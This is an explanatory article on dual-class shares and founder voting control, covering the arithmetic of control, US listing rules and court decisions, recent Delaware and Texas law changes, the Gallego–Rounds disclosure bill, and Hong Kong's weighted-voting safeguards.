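# Legal limits on dual-class shares and founder voting control

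## What are dual-class shares, and how do they give a founder control?

A company with dual-class shares has two or more classes of stock that carry different numbers of votes per share. Typically the public buys ordinary shares with one vote each, while the founders and a few other insiders keep super-voting shares with ten votes each. The founders can then sell most of the company and still outvote the buyers. Ford went public with unequal votes in 1956, Google in 2004, Facebook in 2012 and SpaceX in June 2026.

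### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a unit of ownership. Someone who holds 5% of a company's shares has a claim on 5% of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and gains or loses 5% of any change in its value. That fraction is the holder's economic interest. Shares usually carry votes as well. Shareholders use them mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, and also to approve or reject mergers and changes to the charter, the company's highest governing document. At most American companies every shareholder votes on every board seat, so a holder with more than half the votes can fill every seat.

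Under one share, one vote, a founder who wants more than half the votes must own more than half the stock. American law treats this rule as a default that companies may drop. Petrucci explains in *The Contractual Limits of Control* that the corporate statute of Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, gives each share one vote unless the charter says otherwise, and expressly allows classes of stock with limited or no voting rights. Founders usually write the unequal votes into the charter before the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. After that, changing the charter requires a shareholder vote, and the founder has most of the votes.

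### The arithmetic of control

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, all of them super-voting shares with *k* votes each, and outside investors own the rest with one vote each. For every share in the company the founder then has *kf* votes and the outsiders have 1 − *f*. The founder's portion of all votes, *v*, is

*v* = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

The founder has a majority when *kf* is larger than 1 − *f*, which rearranges to

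*f* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

With one vote per share the threshold is the familiar 50%. With ten it falls to 9.1%, and with twenty to 4.8%.

| Votes per founder share | Economic interest needed for a majority | Votes held by a founder with a 20% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 83.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 96.2% |

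High-vote shares usually carry ten votes each. Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows IPOs, describes twenty as the more extreme case and lists a few outliers: the software companies C3.ai and Expensify gave certain insiders fifty votes per share, and the energy company TerraForm Global gave its insiders a hundred.

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The founder holds 40 shares with ten votes each, and outsiders hold 60 shares with one vote each. The founder therefore has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87%, with an economic interest of 40%. The difference of 47 percentage points is called the wedge.

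Suppose the company then raises money by issuing 100 new ordinary shares. The founder now owns 40 of 200 shares, so the economic interest has halved to 20%. But the founder still has 400 votes against 160 for everyone else, or 71.4% of the total. Under one share, one vote, the same sale would have reduced the founder's share of the votes to 20%. The company could issue 339 new shares in total, more than quadrupling its share count, and the founder would still have a majority of the votes.

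In the other common case, the founder sells shares, say 20 of the 40 they held among the original 100. If the buyers received ten-vote shares, the founder would drop to 200 votes out of 460, or 43.5%, and lose the majority. But most charters provide for super-voting shares to turn into ordinary ones when they change hands. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governing documents of 122 controlled dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, as of 2017. At 92% of them, holders could convert their shares on a sale, and at more than 65% the conversion was automatic. After a sale with conversion, the founder has 200 votes out of 280, or 71.4%. This is the same share of votes as in the first case, because the formula depends only on *f* and *k*, and both are the same. The wedge, however, has grown to 51 points. The founder could sell 30 of the original 40 shares and keep 52.6%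 of the votes, but selling one more would end the majority.

A conversion clause turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones when they are sold, which helps a founder who sells slowly keep control. It can also increase the founder's share of the vote when other early investors sell their super-voting shares. If a founder and a venture capital fund each own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 20 shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 of 280 votes, or 35.7%. Venture capital funds normally sell out within some years of a listing. When this one does, its shares become ordinary and the founder, without buying any shares, now has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%.

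Google followed this path. In 2004 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together owned 28% of the equity and had 32% of the votes. The formula would give them 80%, but many other insiders also held ten-vote shares. By 2015 they had cut their economic interest to 11.9%, and according to Bebchuk and Kastiel their share of the votes had risen above 55%. The formula gives 57%. It works best for a dual-class company whose other insiders have left.

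Founders can increase their voting power through agreements that let them vote other shareholders' shares. When Facebook listed in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg's own shares carried 30.9% of the votes, and agreements with other early shareholders let him direct a further 27.6%.

### Other ways to the same end

Even with many votes per share, a founder must hold some minimum economic interest to keep control. Several other devices reduce or eliminate that minimum.

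Non-voting shares give the public no votes, which amounts to an infinite *k*. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares at its 2017 IPO. Its two founders then held 89% of the votes with about 36% of the equity. A company can also distribute non-voting shares as a dividend. If every shareholder receives one non-voting share for each share held, a founder can sell all the new ones and halve their economic interest without losing any votes. If the dividend is nine shares for each one held, a founder with 10% of the equity can go down to 1% in the same way. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Snap's founders could use up the company's authorized stock this way until each owned about 1.4% of the equity, and together keep a majority of the votes.

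Public shareholders with one vote per share against a founder's ten can rarely win a vote, but they still lose some protections if their shares carry no vote. Solomon (2020), in *The Importance of Inferior Voting Rights in Dual-Class Firms*, points out that some American disclosure duties apply only to voting stock, so a company that has registered only non-voting shares does not have to send its investors a proxy statement, the document that sets out what a shareholder meeting will decide. Those investors also cannot put their own proposals to the meeting.

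A charter can also let one class of stock elect a set number of directors, whatever that class is worth. At the New York Times Company, the controlling family elects 70% of the board with less than 11% of the equity. SpaceX combines this arrangement with stock that carries ten votes per share. Its insiders' class elects 51% of the directors as long as one share of that class remains. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this combination before the listing.

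The most direct device fixes the founding family's percentage of the votes. Ford's charter gives the family 40%, and the company recalculates the votes per family share each year to keep it there (36.8 votes in 2017). The family's economic interest fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015, while its voting power stayed the same. Comcast's founding family has one-third of the votes on less than 1% of the equity, but Comcast adjusts the votes on the public's shares instead, which carry a small fraction of a vote each. Neither family has a majority, but a block of that size usually prevails when thousands of investors hold the rest.

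A company can attach the fixed percentage of the vote to a single share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the AI developer, went public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Anthropic share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, has no economic rights, and is held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The threshold formula doesn't apply to this kind of structure, because votes no longer depend on economic interest.

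Shares with ten votes each are still the most common tool. Of the 122 companies Bebchuk and Kastiel studied, 43% used a ratio of exactly ten to one, 8% used a higher ratio, and 19% had non-voting shares. Another 25% had charters that fixed the insiders' board seats or, rarely, their votes. The remaining 5% had a ratio below ten to one and no such charter provision.

### How common are they?

Dual-class shares were rare in American IPOs for decades but are now common. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026), a running count by a finance professor at the University of Florida, lists 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025 (41%), including 15 of the 31 technology companies. In 1980, 1 of 71 companies had dual-class shares, and in 2000, 25 of 380 did (6.6%). The percentage varies from year to year because there are so few IPOs (it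 was 22% in 2024), but the rise since the early 2010s is too large and steady to be noise.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), give a lower figure for the same year. In their new database of US IPOs, the proportion with dual-class shares rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. They took the dual-class label from Ritter's own data, so the difference comes from the companies they left out. They kept only firms that they could match to two standard financial databases and whose stock traded above $5 in the first month. They dropped property trusts and investment funds, most of which Ritter also excludes, as well as "UP-C" companies, in which a listed corporation sits on top of a partnership and the earlier owners usually hold partnership units alongside a separate class of voting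 stock.

Excluding UP-C companies probably explains much of the gap, since nearly all of them have two classes of stock. Removing nine of them from Ritter's 2025 list would lower the share from 37 of 90 (41%) to 28 of 81 (35%). Ritter's figure is better for measuring how often public investors buy into a company with unequal votes, and Adams and Ferreira's is better for measuring how often a conventional company chooses them. The starting point of "about 10%" fits 2000 to 2012, when their average was 10.0%, better than it fits 2000 alone.

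Dual-class companies are larger on average, so counting companies understates the change. In Adams and Ferreira's data, they made up 26% of IPOs from 2013 to 2025 but 48% of the market value of all companies listing in those years. Among technology companies listing in 2025, they made up close to 95% of the value. The count also doesn't show who holds the super-voting stock. A founder was chief executive at 47% of the dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 38% of the others, so a good many dual-class structures serve a family, a parent company or an investment fund.

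### The case for founder control and the case against

The usual defence of founder control is that it protects a founder from investors who would abandon a good long-term plan at the first bad results. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, by Goshen and Hamdani, gives the most developed version. An "idiosyncratic vision" is a strategy that an entrepreneur sincerely expects to earn above-market returns but cannot prove to outsiders, either because they cannot observe what the entrepreneur knows or because they look at the same facts and disagree. When profits are slow to come, investors cannot tell a sound plan with bad luck from a poor manager, and they may replace the founder too early. Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as their example. Investors controlled his first two car companies. They shut the first down when he insisted on perfecting the design before selling anything, and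 replaced him at the second. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. If such a vision succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, whereas only the founder gains from simply taking money out. Goshen and Hamdani concede that Ford's history does not prove founders right, because the second company became Cadillac under his replacement and also did well. Their main case is also an owner who holds most of the equity along with the votes. A founder who has voting control with only 5% of the equity is just as free to pursue a vision but has much less to lose if it is wrong.

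The main argument against dual-class shares concerns this small stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel compare the founder with the chief executive of a widely held company, who owns little stock but can be dismissed by a board that shareholders elect, and with a majority owner, who cannot be dismissed but bears most of any loss. A founder with a small economic interest and a majority of the votes is safe from dismissal and bears little of the loss. Suppose a decision would reduce the company's value by *L* but give the founder private benefits of control, meaning gains that other shareholders do not share, worth *B*. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the equity bears *fL* of the loss, and so gains from the decision whenever *L* is less than *B*/*f*. For a private benefit of $100 million, a founder with 25% of the equity would accept a loss to the company of up to $400 million, and one with 5% would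 accept up to $2 billion. The tolerable loss rises faster as the stake gets smaller. A fall from 30% to 25% raises it by about $67 million, and a fall from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel acknowledge that courts can block some self-dealing, but many decisions a founder might make for private reasons, such as staying on too long as chief executive or refusing a good takeover offer, look like ordinary business judgment.

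Some economists dispute the claim that unequal votes keep the wrong person in charge. Adams and Ferreira review models in which dual-class stock makes it easier for control to pass to someone better. An incumbent who must sell a large block of equity to hand over control knows more than the buyer about what the block is worth, and may hold out for too high a price until the deal fails. If control sits in a small block, less money is at stake in the disagreement over price, so the sale is more likely to go through. The reasoning is sound only if the founder is willing to sell. Their simple version assumes that the founder takes no private benefits from control, but those benefits are what would make a founder refuse.

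## What do American law and stock exchanges allow?

No federal statute limits how many votes an ordinary American company may attach to a share, and Delaware lets each company decide in its charter. The main limits are in the stock exchanges' listing rules, which bar a listed company from taking votes away from existing shareholders but let a company going public divide the votes however its founders like.

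### How the New York Stock Exchange gave up one share, one vote

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was once much stricter. In 1925 the investment bank Dillon, Read bought the car maker Dodge Brothers and sold non-voting common stock in it to the public, while keeping the voting shares. William Ripley, a Harvard economist, campaigned against such offerings, and in 1926 the exchange began to refuse non-voting common stock. This grew into a general policy of one share, one vote. The exchange made few exceptions, the best known being Ford's listing in 1956. Most large companies wanted to list on the NYSE, so the policy governed much of corporate America even though no statute required it.

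The NYSE's voting policy broke down in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers became common. A hostile bidder buys a company's shares from its shareholders against the wishes of its managers. If the managers hold enough super-voting stock, the bidder can buy every share the public owns and still lose the vote. Managers seeking this protection could move their company to Nasdaq, which had no voting rule, or to the American Stock Exchange, which had a looser one. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE was unwilling to enforce its policy, according to the federal appeals court in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (D.C. Circuit, 1990). In 1986 the exchange asked to relax the policy, which required approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as changes to exchange rules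 do.

The SEC worried about companies changing their voting structure after the public had bought shares. Berger, Gallagher and Davidoff Solomon, in *Bye Bye 80s*, call the restructurings at the media companies Multimedia (1985) and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (1987) the most infamous cases. Shareholders might approve such a change even when it hurt them. Suppose managers own 20 of a company's 100 one-vote shares, and offer every holder the chance to swap each share for one with ten votes, a lower dividend and no market to sell it in. An investor with a tiny stake cannot affect who controls the company, so the higher dividend is worth more to that investor than the extra votes. All the outside investors reason this way and decline. Only the managers swap, which gives them 200 of 280 votes, or 71.4%, in exchange for a slightly lower dividend on their own shares.

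### Rule 19c-4 and the court that struck it down

The SEC did not approve the NYSE's request. In July 1988 it adopted Rule 19c-4, which barred the exchanges from listing any company that took an action "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing the per share voting rights" of its existing common shareholders. The ban applied even if those shareholders had approved the change in a fully informed vote. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and in June 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because Congress had not given the SEC the power to make it. The judges took no position on whether the rule was good policy.

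The SEC relied on section 19(c) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it amend an exchange's rules to make sure that the exchange runs fairly, to bring the rules into line with the Act, or "otherwise in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. The court accepted that a listing standard is an exchange rule, which the SEC can in principle amend. But nobody claimed that unequal voting made the exchanges run unfairly or broke any requirement of the Act, so the SEC had to show that Rule 19c-4 furthered one of the Act's purposes.

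The SEC's best candidate was section 14, which covers proxies, the forms by which absent shareholders authorize someone else to vote for them. The SEC argued that the section's purpose was fair shareholder suffrage. The court answered that a statute's purpose can be described broadly enough to cover almost anything, so a judge has to read it together with the means Congress chose. In section 14 those means were mainly disclosure, with perhaps some control over voting procedure. Congress wanted shareholders to know what they were voting on and left the choice to them, but Rule 19c-4 overrode that choice. The SEC had justified the rule with the collective-action problem described above, and the court did not dispute that the problem was real. But Congress had acted in 1934 on the premise that informed shareholders could protect themselves by voting, and the court wrote that if the SEC thought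 this premise was wrong, "it must turn to Congress."

The judges also asked what limits the SEC's theory had. Listing rules cover independent directors, audit committees, quorums and shareholder approval of large transactions. If the SEC could rewrite the voting rule in the name of fair suffrage, it could rewrite these too, and so use its control over access to the national markets to create a federal corporate law in a field that Congress had left to the states. At oral argument the SEC's lawyer conceded only that further steps of this kind "would present more difficult situations." The only limit the SEC offered was the special history of the NYSE's policy. The court found a few mentions of that policy in 9,500 pages of Senate testimony, and none in the committee reports.

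The court also rejected the SEC's arguments from two other parts of the Act. Section 6(b)(5) requires exchange rules to protect investors and the public interest, but the court read this phrase in light of the more specific standards listed with it, which concern how exchanges run themselves. Section 11A, which Congress added in 1975, calls for fair competition among exchanges, and the SEC argued that exchanges were competing unfairly by lowering their voting standards. The court thought this argument, too, could bring all of state corporate law under the SEC's control. The passages the SEC cited were about the systems that carry price quotations and trading data.

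The decision left open whether some other provision could support a rule like 19c-4, and Congress remained free to write one. Congress has already required equal voting in a few narrow fields. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires it for mutual funds, and the Bankruptcy Code requires companies that reorganize in bankruptcy to prohibit non-voting stock in their charters. If the SEC tried again without new legislation, its odds would be worse than in 1990, because the court then assumed it owed the agency deference on unclear statutes, and the Supreme Court abolished that deference in 2024.

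### The Voting Rights Rule

The exchanges then adopted a version of the SEC's rule themselves. Berger and colleagues attribute this to fear of a political backlash and of a race to the bottom among the exchanges. The Voting Rights Rule (section 313 of the NYSE's manual and Nasdaq's Rule 5640) bars a listed company from disparately reducing or restricting the votes of its existing shareholders. Examples include issuing super-voting stock, offering to exchange existing shares for shares with fewer votes, capping the votes of large holders, and "time-phased" voting, in which shares gain votes the longer someone holds them.

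Structures that a company adopts at or before its IPO are exempt. The usual reason is that IPO buyers can read about the unequal votes in the offering documents and pay less or stay away, whereas someone who bought a one-vote share years ago has already paid for the vote. Because a company that lists with equal votes can almost never adopt unequal votes later, the exemption also gives founders a reason to ask for super-voting stock at the IPO even without a clear need for it.

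The rule still lets a company distribute non-voting stock equally to all its shareholders after the IPO, because every existing share keeps its vote. Google did this, and Facebook tried to. Foreign companies listed in New York may follow their home country's practice instead, if that country's law permits it. Nasdaq has recently applied the rule to dual-class companies that try to postpone a sunset provision.

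### The controlled-company exemption

A founder with most of the votes can opt out of several of the exchanges' other governance rules. The NYSE and Nasdaq normally require a majority of independent directors on the board, and they require independent directors to choose board nominees and set the chief executive's pay. A controlled company, in which one person, group or other company has more than 50% of the votes for directors, may ignore these requirements if it discloses that it is doing so. It must still have an audit committee of independent directors, because federal law has required one since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

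The exemption makes most sense for a company with a majority owner, such as a subsidiary whose parent kept 80% of the stock. But the test is based on votes, not economic interest, so a founder with ten-vote shares can qualify with less than 10% of the equity. The voting blocks of the Ford family and Comcast's founding family would be too small to qualify.

### What Delaware permits, and what a shareholder can do about it

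Delaware lets founders hold power through contracts as well as stock. Shobe and Shobe's *Contractual Control in Dual-Class Corporations* studied dual-class IPOs from 2000 to 2021 and found that more than a quarter of the companies also gave insiders significant rights by contract. Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had ten-vote shares and more than 90% of the votes at the 2014 IPO. An agreement also let him veto many of the board's decisions.

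Even a holder with 90% of the votes can gain from a contract that grants veto rights, because the board decides many matters without a shareholder vote, such as whether to borrow and when to issue stock. The contract can also outlast the super-voting shares. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for corporate disputes, held that the vetoes in such a contract at Moelis were invalid because they left the board unable to run the company. The legislature changed the statute the same year to allow these agreements. A law that limited only the votes per share would still allow control through such contracts.

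The other shareholders can only sell their shares or sue. In *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma*, de Fontenay calls the threat of a lawsuit the only material check on a controlling shareholder, since nobody can take over the company or replace its board without the controller's consent. Shareholders sue for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of directors and controllers to act in the interest of the company and all its shareholders. They often bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

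Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally defer to directors who have no personal interest in a decision. When a controller was on both sides of a deal, the courts traditionally applied a much stricter test, entire fairness, which required the controller to justify both the terms and the process. The controller could avoid this test by agreeing at the outset that the deal needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the shares the controller did not own. This gave outside shareholders a veto, but only over conflicted deals. They could not successfully sue or outvote a founder who merely stuck with a failing strategy.

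### How Delaware and Texas narrowed the lawsuits

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which requires only one of those approvals for most deals between a company and its controller, either from a committee of disinterested directors or from a vote of the disinterested shareholders. A deal that takes the company private still needs both. Most controllers will presumably choose the committee, whose members owe their seats to the controller's votes. If the board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, a court must now generally presume that the director is disinterested. The law also frees controllers from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and lets shareholders inspect fewer internal records before they sue.

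The statute also changed who counts as a controller, which Delaware courts used to decide case by case. A controller must now have a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial power to have equivalent control. The Court of Chancery had treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controller in a dispute over a pay package he received when he held about 22% of the stock, which would be too little under the new definition. A founder with most of the votes is a controller under either test, so the single approval matters much more to such a founder than the new definition does.

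De Fontenay gives the best defence of the change. Almost anything a controlled company does can look like a conflict to a resourceful plaintiff's lawyer, so the old rules burdened these companies with procedure and litigation and removed the speed that is supposed to be the advantage of having a controller. Controllers could also move their companies out of Delaware, as Tesla had done by reincorporating in Texas, and TripAdvisor and Dropbox by reincorporating in Nevada. Others could stay private, since federal deregulation from the 1980s onward has let companies raise almost unlimited money without going public. Public investors would then have no chance to buy the shares on any terms. But de Fontenay finds little evidence that Delaware's judges had suddenly become stricter, and thinks no one can tell whether shareholders will gain or lose from the new law.

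One of de Fontenay's examples of the burden also supports the other side. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting stock, which would have let Zuckerberg sell most of his shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before trial. Facebook spent time and money on the lawsuit, but the suit also stopped Zuckerberg from widening the gap between his voting power and his ownership stake, which no shareholder vote could have done.

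The dispute over Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, a software company in which Oracle's founder Larry Ellison had a large stake, is just as ambiguous. Ellison won, but only after more than five years of litigation, including a full trial and an appeal. In *Who Will Control AI?*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) names Ellison among those who benefit from Delaware's new law and calls the changes in several states a race to the bottom.

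Texas went further in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of its stock, up to 3%. The board can adopt this threshold in the bylaws without a shareholder vote. The law also writes the business judgment rule, a presumption in directors' favor, into statute. To hold a director liable, a shareholder must now overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

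Supporters of a threshold argue that a plaintiff with almost nothing at stake has little reason to care whether a suit helps the company, so the lawyers, who earn fees from a settlement, make the real decisions. Richard Tornetta, who brought the case over Musk's pay, owned nine Tesla shares. He won an order cancelling a package worth about $56 billion, but Delaware's supreme court restored it in December 2025. However, the stake needed to meet a percentage threshold grows with the company. A 3% stake is worth $30 million at a $1 billion company and $30 billion at a $1 trillion company. Only a few very large institutions could hold $30 billion, and they seldom bring suits of this kind. If the founder owns 40% of the equity, 3% of the whole company is 5% of the rest. Renta concludes that the threshold protects insiders from almost all shareholder suits. That is about right for derivative suits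 at the largest companies, including SpaceX if it adopts the threshold that Texas, where it is incorporated, allows. It is too broad for shareholder suits in general, because the threshold does not cover federal securities-fraud claims or suits over harm to the shareholders themselves.

These changes also weaken a current argument for repealing the Voting Rights Rule. Berger and colleagues want the exchanges to drop the rule and let state courts judge each change in voting rights on its merits. They cite widespread shareholder litigation as one reason investors no longer need a flat ban. (Berger's law firm advised a company that wanted to postpone its sunset.) Since the start of 2025, Delaware and Texas have made shareholder litigation harder to bring and to win, so repeal would now leave investors with less protection than it would have before.

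The SEC is unlikely to fill the gap. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in April 2026 that states should regulate corporate governance and that the SEC should keep to its role "as a disclosure agency," as quoted by Berger and colleagues. The SEC is also preparing to hand its oversight of shareholder proposals to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*.

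### The Gallego–Rounds bill

Congress is considering a bill that would require more disclosure about dual-class shares but would not limit anyone's votes. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act* (2026) in February 2026. It would order the SEC to make every company with unequal voting classes publish two percentages for each director, board nominee, top executive and holder of at least 5% of the votes: the person's portion of the shares that can vote for directors, and the person's portion of the votes. The difference between the two would be close to the wedge.

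Many companies already publish this information. Meta, for example, clearly states that Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Senate takes aim, gently, at tech companies’ supervoting stock*). But in 2018 a panel of investors that advises the SEC named Nike and Snap among the companies that did not make it clear to shareholders. Rounds presents the bill as compatible with dual-class shares, which he says can be important for family businesses (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego, Rounds Introduce Bill to Increase Transparency for Everyday Investors*). CII supports the bill.

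The bill's first percentage counts only shares that can vote for directors, so it leaves out non-voting stock. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the public owns the other 90, which have no vote, the founder would report 100% of the voting shares and 100% of the votes. The reported wedge would be zero, but the real one would be 90 points. Counting all common shares in the first percentage would correct this. Companies that have sold only non-voting stock might not send out proxy statements at all, although the bill would let the SEC require the figures in other filings.

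The SEC could probably adopt such a rule without a new statute, since the D.C. Circuit said the purpose of section 14 was disclosure in proxy material. The bill would require it to do so. The idea has wide support in the House, which passed a similar bill in 2023 and another in July 2025, the second by 381 votes to 31 (POPVOX, *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act*, 2025). The House then put the same requirement into a larger package on capital markets, the INVEST Act. One member tried to remove it in December 2025 and lost by 374 votes to 54 (PolicySoup, *INVEST Act of 2025*, 2025). The House passed the package by 302 votes to 123 (Congressional Research Service, *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*, 2026).

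The legislation has stalled in the Senate. The 2023 bill died there, and the INVEST Act and the Gallego–Rounds bill both went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act* (2026) lists the Gallego–Rounds bill as still in committee.

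## How do Hong Kong and Singapore limit weighted voting rights?

Hong Kong and Singapore kept to one share, one vote until 2018. They now accept companies whose shares carry unequal votes, but on conditions that no American exchange imposes. Both cap the votes per share, count a founder's shares at one vote each on certain decisions, and normally end the extra votes when the founder leaves the board. These conditions are part of the exchanges' listing rules, which bind only companies that list there.

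### Alibaba and the end of Hong Kong's ban

Hong Kong uses the term weighted voting rights (WVR) for any voting or governance power out of proportion to a holder's stake. Because Hong Kong banned WVR, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, whose senior partners wanted the right to nominate most of its board, went public in New York in 2014. It was the largest of many companies to list in the United States instead. HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), a consultation paper from the company that runs the Hong Kong exchange, counts 39 Chinese "new economy" companies with WVR that listed in the United States between 2008 and 2017 although they were big enough for Hong Kong's main market. They raised US$35.9 billion, equal to 13.3% of the money raised in Hong Kong IPOs in that decade.

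GlobalCapital's *Three cheers for SGX dual-class move* describes Hong Kong's regulators as initially rejecting unequal votes outright. On 30 April 2018 the exchange added Chapter 8A to its listing rules, allowing unequal votes subject to safeguards. The smartphone maker Xiaomi was the first company to use that route for an IPO, according to KrASIA's *Singapore Exchange accepts dual-class shares to attract startup listings*. The text of the chapter, HKEX's *Weighted Voting Rights*, still calls one share, one vote the "optimum method of empowering shareholders."

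### What Chapter 8A requires

Only a company listing for the first time may have WVR, and it must be large and, in the exchange's judgment, innovative. Until July 2026, it had to be worth at least HK$40 billion (about US$5.1 billion), or at least HK$10 billion with annual revenue of HK$1 billion. It also needs a record of fast growth and a meaningful investment from at least one sophisticated outside investor. The exchange set these requirements to keep WVR rare.

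Everyone who holds super-voting shares at the listing must be a director with an active executive role and a material part in the company's growth. A trust or private company may hold the shares on a founder's behalf, but an investment fund may not hold them for itself. Under this rule, Google's early investors would have had ordinary shares from the listing onward. The founders would have started with a larger share of the votes, but that share could not have grown as those investors sold.

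The founder's extra power must consist of extra votes at shareholder meetings, attached to a class of shares that otherwise has the same rights as ordinary stock. This seems to exclude SpaceX's rule that insiders elect most of the directors, and it clearly excludes a single controlling share like Anthropic's. It also excludes the nomination right that Alibaba's partners wanted.

Until July 2026, no share could carry more than ten votes, and the super-voting shareholders together had to own at least 10% of the equity at listing. (The exchange could accept less at a very large company, and gave a value above HK$80 billion as an example.) These limits still allow a founder to hold a majority of the votes, because with ten votes per share a majority requires only 9.1% of the equity. A founder who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. The minimum stake does, however,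 make founders initially bear at least a tenth of any loss.

Ordinary shareholders must also always have at least 10% of the votes, which limits founders with large stakes. A founder whose shares all carry ten votes can own no more than 47.4% of the equity, and one who owns 60% can have only six votes per share. Snap's IPO of non-voting shares would have failed this test. Ordinary shareholders cannot win many votes with 10%, but those with 10% of the votes, counted at one vote per share, must also be able to call a shareholder meeting and add resolutions to its agenda.

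On five kinds of decision each super-voting share counts as one vote:

- changes to the company's constitution
- changes to the rights attached to any class of shares
- the appointment or removal of an independent director
- the appointment or removal of the auditors
- a voluntary winding-up

A founder with 10% of the equity and 52.6% of the votes has only 10% of the votes when the company elects an independent director, so outside investors can choose someone the founder opposes. Hong Kong requires independent directors to fill at least a third of the board. The founder's weighted votes still decide the other seats, so the founder keeps control of the board. In the United States, by contrast, a founder with most of the votes elects the independent directors too.

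Under a note to the rule, outside investors can use these votes to block a founder's proposal to change the constitution, but not to remove the founder's super-voting rights. Removing those rights requires the consent of the super-voting class.

Each company must also have a corporate governance committee made up only of independent directors. The committee reviews whether managers are running the company for the benefit of all its shareholders, examines dealings between the company and the founder, and reports at least twice a year. It can recommend that the board reject a deal but cannot block it. The company must retain a compliance adviser permanently and must print the warning "A company controlled through weighted voting rights" on the front of its reports and listing documents.

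After listing, a company may not raise the number of votes per super-voting share or the proportion of its shares that are super-voting. If it buys back ordinary shares, the founder must convert some super-voting shares into ordinary ones so that this proportion doesn't rise. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 10 super-voting shares with ten votes each. If the company buys back 20 ordinary shares, the founder must convert two super-voting shares and then has 82 of 152 votes, or 53.9%. Without the conversion, the founder would have 100 of 170 votes, or 58.8%.

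The rule fixes the proportion of shares, but each person's share of the votes can still change. If one of two co-founders leaves the board, the departing founder's shares become ordinary and the other's voting power rises, as it does in an American company when an early investor sells.

Founders lose their weighted votes if they die, leave the board or become incapacitated, or if the exchange finds them unfit to be directors, for instance after a fraud conviction. They also lose the extra votes on any shares they transfer, so heirs cannot inherit control. Pledging the shares as security for a loan does not count as a transfer. The weighted votes have no time limit, and founders can use them in their own re-election as directors. A healthy founder who obeys the rules can therefore stay in control for as long as their economic interest is large enough.

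HKEX defends this long list of safeguards by arguing that Hong Kong tries to prevent abuse, whereas investors in the United States can seek redress afterwards, fairly cheaply, through securities class actions. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because securities suits mostly concern misleading statements, not bad management.

Many of these safeguards do not apply to companies already listed abroad. Companies from outside Greater China and Chinese companies covered by a grandfathering rule may keep their existing voting structures when they list in Hong Kong. Three of the grandfathered companies have listed there with 15 or 20 votes per share. An American company with a clean record on the NYSE or Nasdaq could probably list with an even higher ratio.

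### The July 2026 reform

In 2026 the exchange loosened the main numerical requirements in Chapter 8A. It consulted from March to May, and the new rules took effect on 24 July, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026).

A company can now qualify to list with weighted voting rights on market value alone if it is worth at least HK$20 billion (about US$2.6 billion), down from HK$40 billion. The alternative test fell from a market value of HK$10 billion and revenue of HK$1 billion to HK$6 billion and HK$600 million. A company worth at least HK$40 billion at listing may now give its founders 20 votes per share instead of ten. The founders' combined stake may be as low as 5% if it is worth at least HK$4 billion. The exchange also widened its test of innovation to admit companies with a new business model but no new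 technology. Only new applicants can use the higher ratio, according to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026), so founders of companies already listed cannot raise their votes.

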